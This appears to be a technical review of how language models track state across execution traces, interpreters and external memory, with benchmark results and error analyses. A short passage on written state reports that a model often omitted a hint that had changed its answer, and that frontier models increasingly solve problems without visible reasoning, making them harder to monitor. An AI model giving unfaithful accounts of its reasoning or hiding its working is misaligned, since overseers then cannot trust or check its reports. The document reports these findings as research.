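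CWM ran out of tokens on 0.8 percent of the CruxEval-O programs and 4.1 percent of the HumanEval programs, where this accounted for nearly half of all failures. Rahmani attributes these failures to the number of tokens needed to write the state at every step, not to mistakes in execution. But in one of the examples, the model probably ran out of tokens because it had simulated a loop wrongly. The program loops over a copy of part of a list while inserting items into the original. Rahmani describes the result as an infinite loop, but in Python the copy does not grow, so the real loop ends.

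#### Errors in strings

Most of the other errors involved strings, pieces of text that a program handles as data. Strings made up 46 percent of the correct outputs on CruxEval-O but 73 percent of the wrong answers. On HumanEval, they made up 17 percent of the correct outputs and 44 percent of the wrong answers. Dictionaries made up 8 percent of the correct outputs on CruxEval-O but none of the wrong answers.

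Rahmani traces this to tokenization. The same characters can merge into different tokens depending on their neighbours. One program splits the string "a-.-.b" wherever "-." occurs. The correct result is "a", an empty string and "b", but CWM gave "a", "-" and "b". On its own, "-." is one token, but the tokenizer splits the full string into "a", "-", ".-", "." and "b", so a model that looks for the separator by matching tokens will not find it.

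To separate the effect of strings from that of program structure, Rahmani tested functions applied one after another to the same value. For seven other types of data, including numbers and lists, CWM was right on all 70 programs with five functions in a row. For strings, the test used functions that CWM could apply singly with 95.3 percent accuracy on average:

| Functions in a row | Accuracy on strings | Expected if errors were independent |
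|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 91% |
| 3 | 58% | 87% |
| 4 | 39% | 82% |
| 5 | 25% | 79% |

Accuracy falls much faster than the single-function scores would predict. An intermediate string may be harder to process than the strings in the single-function tests, because the earlier functions have lengthened it or broken it into unusual tokens. The comparison between strings and other data is also imperfect, because several of the functions for other data are trivial, such as returning the input unchanged, while the string functions include rotating the text and alternating upper and lower case.

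Rahmani also rewrote the failing programs so that the trace would show more intermediate values, sometimes by having the program examine a string one character at a time. This raised accuracy on CruxEval-O from 85.0 to 90.4 percent, though the score could not go down because only failing programs were rewritten. On the string compositions the gain was just 3 to 5 points, so hidden intermediate values explain few of those errors. Tokenization remains a plausible cause of many of them, but testing it properly would require a similar model that reads individual characters.

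### Updating the state and keeping one's place

Rahmani used the permutation task to test much longer traces. Each program has five variables and between 8 and 128 lines that reassign all five at once, such as `a, b, c, d, e = c, e, b, a, d`. For each line, CWM copies the line into its trace and then writes the new values. An answer counts as correct only if all five final values are right.

Accuracy collapsed beyond 64 lines. Rahmani then supplied the correct next line at every step, so the model only had to write the values. Accuracy at 128 lines rose to 90 percent, which corresponds to about 99.9 percent accuracy per update if a wrong state never corrects itself.

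An example with three variables shows what usually went wrong. The values were a = 6, b = 8 and c = 6, and the next line of the program was `a, b, c = b, a, c`. CWM miscopied it as `a, b, c = c, a, b` and wrote 6, 6 and 8, which are the correct values for the miscopied line.

So CWM can update a written state very reliably, but it loses track of where it is in the program. Each update depends only on the latest values and one line of code, so the result doesn't conflict with the theoretical limit on transformers.

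To keep its place, the model has to retrieve the right line of the program, and these programs make that unusually hard. There are only 120 ways to rearrange five variables, so a program with 128 such lines must repeat some of them. If the model searches for the line it copied last, it may find more than one match. It could use the order of the lines instead, but Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger found that in smaller models, order signals became blurred in the middle of long lists. Rahmani did not examine CWM's activations, so both explanations are guesses. Numbering the lines in the program and the trace would be a simple test of both.

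Ordinary programs have more features that help a model keep its place. In Meta's own analysis of CruxEval traces, 96.5 percent of the copied lines and 96.9 percent of the states were exactly right, so copying was about as reliable as updating. Rahmani also tested GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, and its accuracy fell as the programs got longer. But Rahmani prompted GPT-5 to output only the final values, so the comparison provides little evidence about how much writing states out helps.

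### Learning from occasional printed states

Writing out the full state after every line takes many extra tokens, and most code on the internet doesn't include such a trace. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) studied what models learn when the state appears less often. They turned the permutation task into transcripts of interactive Python sessions. Most commands rearrange five variables, and an occasional `print` command reveals part of the current state.

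Next-token training rewards a model for tracking the variables only if some later token depends on their values, as a printed value does. If every print showed the whole state, however, the model could ignore everything before the latest print.

Siems and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a pretrained transformer, on transcripts with 64 commands. When each command swapped only two variables, accuracy fell as prints became less frequent, from one after every command to one after every four. When commands could rearrange all five variables, the model failed unless a print followed every command.

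They then trained three networks from scratch, each with 280 million parameters. One was a transformer and the others were versions of DeltaNet, a recurrent network that multiplies its memory at each token by

$$A = I - \beta k k^\top$$

where $k$ is a vector of length 1. In the standard version, $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1. In the extended version it can reach 2, which makes $A$ a reflection that can swap two memory entries.

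The training transcripts had up to 64 commands, with at most eight commands from one print to the next. Only the extended DeltaNet learned the task reliably, and it remained accurate with 128 commands and prints 16 commands apart. One of its heads in layer 12 set $\beta$ to about 2 at most tokens. In theory the network needs this mechanism, and it learned it from the printed values alone. Restricting that head to the standard range sharply reduced accuracy, while restricting any other head in the layer had no effect.

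#### When a change is not visible

In these transcripts, the text always shows which variables a command rearranges. In real code this is often not visible, for example when a branch depends on a random number or on data from another system. Siems and colleagues point out that uncertainty also arises when a model skips a computationally heavy loop or has to work backwards from an output to the input.

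The model then needs to track how likely each possible state is. Suppose b and c start with known values, and a hidden coin flip decides whether they swap. Each value is then equally likely to be in either variable. If a print statement shows that b has kept its value, c must have kept its value too, and the probability that each variable holds its original value should return to 1.

A *linear* recurrent network such as DeltaNet has difficulty with that last step. The print lets it set the entry for b to 1 directly. But the text contains no information about c, and the network can't rescale the remaining probabilities, because dividing by their total is not a linear operation. The entry for c stays at 1/2. It falls to 1/4 after another hidden flip and another print of b, and to less than a trillionth after 40 rounds. Eventually it becomes too small for the computer to represent.

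Printing each variable from time to time prevents this, and so does using a recurrent network that can rescale its memory at every step. Siems and colleagues derived this result for two natural ways of storing the probabilities, and a better one could still exist. Their experiments with trained networks covered only visible changes.

Traces like CWM's have a different problem with hidden branches. The format allows only one value per variable, so the model has to guess an outcome, and it then writes every later line as if that guess were correct.

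### What a reader can learn from written state

A written state is much easier to inspect than a residual stream because people can read and check it, but the model may not have used it to reach its answer. In an Anthropic test described in Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint in only 25 percent of the cases where the hint had changed its answer.

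Frontier models also increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, according to tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) treats this as part of a wider decline in the properties that allow people to oversee models. The news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing out its working, while the limit for earlier models in the tests was about 6 minutes.

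## Handing the state to an interpreter or an external memory

A language model can translate a problem into code or database instructions and have an external program store and update the state. An interpreter applies the hundredth change to a variable as accurately as the first, so the main risk is that the model translates the problem incorrectly.

Suppose Box 0 holds a pill, Box 1 a map and Box 2 another pill. The text says to remove the pill from Box 0, swap the contents of Boxes 1 and 2, and put a key into Box 1. A model that tracks the boxes in writing might produce this:

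```
start    0: pill    1: map         2: pill
remove   0: empty   1: map         2: pill
swap     0: empty   1: pill        2: map
put      0: empty   1: pill, key   2: map
```

With an interpreter, it writes a program instead:

```
box = {0: ["pill"], 1: ["map"], 2: ["pill"]}
box[0].remove("pill")
box[1], box[2] = box[2], box[1]
box[1].append("key")
print(box[1])
```

Python prints the pill and the key. The second pill causes no trouble, although a removed duplicate often made CodeLlama-13B leave out the remaining one, because the second line removes a pill from one particular list. Errors can enter at these points:

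| Step | Written state | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the sentences | The model can misread or skip one | The model can misread or skip one |
| Choosing how to store the state | Little risk | The model can choose a form that loses information |
| Applying each change | The model can get it wrong | Exact |
| Carrying over everything else | The model can miscopy it | Exact |
| Giving the answer | The model can read the wrong entry | The model can print the wrong entry or miscopy the output |

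A wrong program may run without an error message. Suppose the model writes the swap as `box[1] = box[2]` followed by `box[2] = box[1]`. The first line discards the map and makes both boxes refer to the same list, so the key then appears in both. The program still gives the right answer for Box 1, but for Box 2 it gives "pill, key" instead of "map". The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that running a program does not check whether it describes the problem correctly.

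### Early versions of the idea

*PAL* (program-aided language models, 2022) had models write Python for 13 mathematical, symbolic and algorithmic tasks, which an interpreter ran to get the answers. This was more accurate than having much larger models reason in text. *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022), released the same month, reported an average gain of about 12 percent over chain of thought on eight sets of mathematics and finance questions.

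Some instructions do not translate into ordinary code. If a text says to remove everything fragile from Box 2, the model can write `is_fragile(item)`, but Python has no such function. In *Chain of Code* (2023), the interpreter runs the lines it can, and the model simulates the results of the others. The state is exact except where it depends on the model's judgement of what is fragile. In execution traces like CWM's, by contrast, the model predicts the effect of every line.

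### The same models with and without a tool

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) makes the most direct comparison on state tracking, using 12 models from 2024 and 2025. In its main task, the model gets a row of 8, 12 or 16 items and has to put them in a target order by swapping neighbours. Any correct sequence of swaps counts, however long. Choosing the swaps is easy in principle, since repeatedly swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order always produces the target order, so most of the difficulty should lie in keeping track of the row.

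In one condition, the models reasoned step by step in text, and in another, they could call a program that finds the shortest solution. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy by the minimum number of swaps needed to solve the puzzle.

| Swaps needed | Reasoning in text | With the solver |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 87.5% | 94.2% |
| 11–20 | 64.5% | 93.8% |
| 21–30 | 43.0% | 92.1% |
| 31–40 | 25.8% | 89.4% |
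| 41–50 | 13.9% | 86.7% |
| More than 50 | 6.6% | 82.3% |

On puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps, the 12 models scored 17 to 42 percent when they worked in text and 76 to 94 percent when they used the solver. GPT-4o used 312 tokens and 3.1 seconds per puzzle with the solver, compared with 1,847 tokens and 12.3 seconds without it.

Results were similar on Python programs with 3 to 8 variables, 5 to 40 statements and no loops. With a tool, accuracy rose from 16.8 to 77.1 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, from 27.8 to 89.2 percent for GPT-4o and from 41.2 to 94.1 percent for o3-mini.

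Guo and colleagues acknowledge that these gains are an upper limit on the benefit. In the swapping task, the model only has to pass two lists to a perfect solver and copy back the solution, without writing a program. The researchers attribute the remaining failures to formatting, parsing and copying between model and tool. A limit of 8,192 tokens may also have cut off some of the longest written attempts.

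Without help, the models fell to 50 percent accuracy at between 19 and 31 swaps. Guo and colleagues argue that this reflects a limit of the transformer architecture, partly because training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 correct solutions raised its accuracy beyond 20 swaps by only 0.9 points. A result from one small model is weak evidence for that. CWM, also a transformer, usually handled much longer sequences correctly when Rahmani supplied each next line. It had less state to track, but the result suggests that training and format strongly affect the sequence length at which accuracy collapses.

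#### Is it the code or the interpreter?

Writing code might help simply because it makes a model state the problem precisely. In *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, Song, Yue and Zhang (2025) separated this effect from that of running the code. They tested DeepSeek-V3, Qwen 3 and the reasoning versions of both on puzzles that require long sequences of moves, including the Tower of Hanoi with 13 disks, which takes at least 8,191 moves, and Blocks World, in which the model rearranges stacks of coloured blocks. The table gives the number of successes in five attempts.

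| Method | Hanoi, 13 disks (each of the four models) | 13 blocks, DeepSeek-V3 | 13 blocks, DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Write code and simulate running it | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Write code and run it in Python | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Save notes and continue in a new step | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The interpreter accounted for nearly all the difference. Part of the reason is that DeepSeek-V3 could write only about 8,000 tokens at a time, too few to list 8,191 moves. But models also have trouble carrying out the steps, even apart from the length limit. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which introduced this set of puzzles, found that reasoning models still failed at about the same puzzle sizes when the prompt gave them the algorithm.

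With real Python, each model's score on a given puzzle was the same at every size from 3 to 13. For example, DeepSeek-V3 solved Blocks World once in five attempts whether there were 3 blocks or 13. We would expect this if success depends on whether the program is right and hardly at all on the length of the computation.

No model, with any tool, solved a puzzle about swapping two groups of checkers, even with only three checkers on each side. Song and colleagues conclude that some reasoning tasks are still too hard for the models. But the three-checker version has only 140 possible arrangements, and a short search program can solve it, so the models more likely failed because they wrote faulty programs or presented the moves incorrectly.

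In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) prove that tools let a model use strategies that would be impossible or far too long in text alone. For example, a model that traces a long loop in text can run out of tokens.

#### Stories are harder to turn into code

The puzzles above have exact rules. *Code-enabled language models can outperform reasoning models on diverse tasks* (Zhang, Colas and colleagues, 2025) includes a test closer to ordinary language, with 59 stories about people moving objects. The model has to infer where someone would look for an object, and it can switch between reasoning in text and running Python.

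| Model | No code | Code, no examples | Code, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 55.1% | 56.4% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 54.2% | 49.2% | 60.6% |
| Qwen 3 30B Instruct | 61.4% | 43.2% | 64.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 54.2% | 47.0% | 57.2% |

Without examples, access to Python made three of the four models worse. A program can store where each object is, but the model first has to decide from the story who saw which move. The examples came from the models' own solutions to five training problems, and they may explain some of the improvement, rather than the code. With so few stories, the smaller differences in the last column could also be due to chance.

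On average across the study's eight tasks, three of the four models with code and examples did better than their counterparts trained for reasoning, and they were 10 to 81 percent more token-efficient.

### Keeping state in an external memory

An interpreter session usually ends with the task, but an *agent*, a model that acts over many steps by using tools, may need information for much longer. It can store that information in notes, files, a database or a structured record, and read back what it needs.

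The simplest agents keep everything in the conversation, so the model has to work out the current state from an ever longer history. In *SKILL.state* (2026), the model never sees that history. At each step it receives the instructions, a structured record of the state and the latest observation. The model proposes a change, and a program checks it and updates the record. *FlowState* (2026) uses a similar cycle. In simplified form,

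$$S_{t+1} = \text{Commit}\big(S_t, \text{Validate}(\Delta_t)\big)$$

where $S_t$ is the stored state and $\Delta_t$ is the change the model proposes. The model doesn't have to rewrite the whole state, which removes the risk of miscopying the parts that stay the same. A check of this kind could reject an instruction to take a key from an empty box. It could not detect that the model had put the key in the wrong box, if that box exists and has room.

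#### What an external memory gains

The benefit depends on whether the model or the external system updates the state. When the memory is a set of notes, the model still has to work out every change itself. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models files to record visited states, dead ends and possible answers. Of the eight models that could use the files properly, seven were no more accurate on 1,040 planning problems than with ordinary chain of thought. In the experiments by Song and colleagues, saved notes raised DeepSeek-R1's score in Blocks World from 0 to 4 out of 5 with 11 blocks, but the model had no successes with 13.

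A more structured memory can track some of the state for the model. In *Clueing up LLMs with Tool-Augmented Deductive Reasoning* (2026), models played the detective game Clue with a table of the remaining possibilities. The table reduced incorrect deductions overall, but GPT-4o-mini made them at about the same rate with or without it.

Memory tools may help recurrent models more, because they must otherwise fit the whole past into a fixed-size vector. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) trained such models to use an external memory through movable pointers. On a task that gives a graph and its input values as Python code, the models generalised from smaller graphs to ones with 1,000 nodes. They generalised much less well on the Tower of Hanoi, where the number of moves grows exponentially with the number of disks.

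#### How an external memory fails

*MemFail* (Garg, Song and Kolhe, 2026) divides the work of a memory system into summarisation, storage and retrieval, and provides tests that target each one. Suppose an agent learns that the pill has moved from Box 2 to Box 1. The summary might mention the pill but not the box. The system might add "the pill is in Box 1" without marking the older entry as out of date. Or it might store both entries correctly but return the old one when the agent asks about the pill.

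Many systems retrieve entries by their similarity to the question, but an outdated entry about the pill can resemble the question as closely as the current one. *Beyond Semantic Organization* (2026) argues that organising memory by similarity also scatters a task's state across separate entries, which makes errors hard to trace.

Updating is harder when new information contradicts an old entry without mentioning it. *STALE* (2026) tested this with 400 scenarios and 1,200 questions. Models could recognise that a memory was out of date and still fail to act on the new information. They also tended to accept questions based on the old information. Changes that affect several memories were especially difficult. If a user moves to another city, the system has to update their address, the entry about being able to walk to work, and the plan based on not needing a car.

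*PACMI* (2026) tests chains of this kind, in which one memory supports a second, which supports a third. Some of its questions are about the past, so the store has to keep old facts and record when they stopped being true. The software does not always allow this. According to *StaleBench* (2026), one system does not return the dates when a memory was valid, and an updated memory keeps the metadata of the entry it replaced.

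Memory failures can also be hard to notice. *StaleBench* reports that a check of its experimental set-ups found one that returned only 2 of the 14 memories it held but still produced plausible-looking scores. The paper attributes the failure to the researchers' own configuration, not to the memory system.

An exact store also preserves the model's mistakes. *InfiAgent* (2026) keeps an agent's state in files and reports that a longer context was no substitute for them. But it warns that later steps may build on a wrong conclusion the model has written to a file.

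### What the model still has to track

A tool receives only what the model passes to it. If a story contains the sentence "she put it back in the other box", the model still has to solve the binding and retrieval problem, working out what "it" is and which box is "the other", before it can write `box[2].append("pill")`. If the model picks a neighbouring item by mistake, the interpreter stores the wrong item.

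The model also has to track which commands it has already run and which variable holds the current state. If it repeats `box[1].append("key")` after an interruption, Box 1 will contain two keys. A model that copies the boxes into a new variable halfway through a session may update the copy and then print the original.

Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, measured how well a model carries state between calls to tools that do not store it. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, compute MD5, a standard function that turns a text into a fixed-length code. It updates four large numbers over 64 rounds. Exact tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to pass the four numbers between 196 successive calls.

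With one provider, 34 of 105 runs produced a code, and 21 of those were correct. The other 71 runs stopped early, went in circles or were development runs that the experimenters had abandoned. When a finished run was wrong, the tools had done their part correctly. The most common error was in the step that ends each round, when the four numbers change places:

$$(a, b, c, d) \leftarrow (d, b_{\text{new}}, b, c)$$

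This is a small permutation task that the model had to do 64 times. Seven of the long runs also skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47. If the tools had kept the four numbers between calls, the model could not have put them in the wrong order. Access to exact tools is therefore not enough when the model has to carry the state between calls.

Success also collapsed when the experimenters removed the model's earlier reasoning from its context. Putting that reasoning in the model's visible messages instead did not help, perhaps because the model had learned to look for it in the reasoning channel.

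*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a simpler task, in which models look up numbers and add them to a running total. The models did each part accurately over many turns when tested on it alone, but struggled to do both at once.

The model must also decide when to use the tool. *R1-Code-Interpreter* (2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 58.6 percent with text alone and 70.9 percent with its own code interpreter, but that models often choose badly between the two. In *ToolMATH* (2026), GPT-5 tended to solve problems directly instead of making long chains of tool calls. Its accuracy stayed high, so this was not necessarily a mistake, but the test is weak evidence of how it would handle a long chain. Relying too much on the tool can also do harm. *From Proof to Program* (2025) describes models that replace an argument with a calculation, even when their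 code runs correctly.

### The four places compared

None of these experiments compares activations, written text, an interpreter and a memory store using the same model and task, so the table below combines results from different settings. The first row, on activations, draws on *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, in which small and older models did much worse after two updates. Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o declined less, especially with chain of thought. Claims marked M are based on measurement, and those marked R on reasoning.

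| | Activations | Written text | Interpreter | Memory store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactness over long sequences | Small and older models decline sharply after two updates (M) | GPT-4o fell from 87.5 to 6.6 percent as puzzles got longer (M) | Exact at any length if the program is right (R); GPT-4o scored 82.3 percent on the longest puzzles with a solver (M) | Entries stay as written (R), but models often fail to apply updates (M) |
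| Cost | No extra tokens (R) | Grows with the number of steps (M) | About a sixth of the tokens of written reasoning, with a ready-made solver (M) | Extra reading and writing throughout the task (R) |
| Readability | Requires probes and patching, which can mislead (M) | Easy to read, but the model may not use what it writes (M) | Easy to read and run again (R) | Easy to read, but outdated entries may look current (R) |
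| Fit with vague language | Good, since the model needs no formal definitions (R) | Good, since text can express doubt (R) | Poor without examples, when three of four models did worse on stories (M) | Can hold vague statements (R), but models struggle to apply what a new one changes (M) |
| Typical failure | Confusing neighbouring items, or omitting a second copy of a removed object (M) | A miscopied value or line that later steps build on (M) | A wrong program that runs without an error message (R) | Treating an outdated entry as current (M) |
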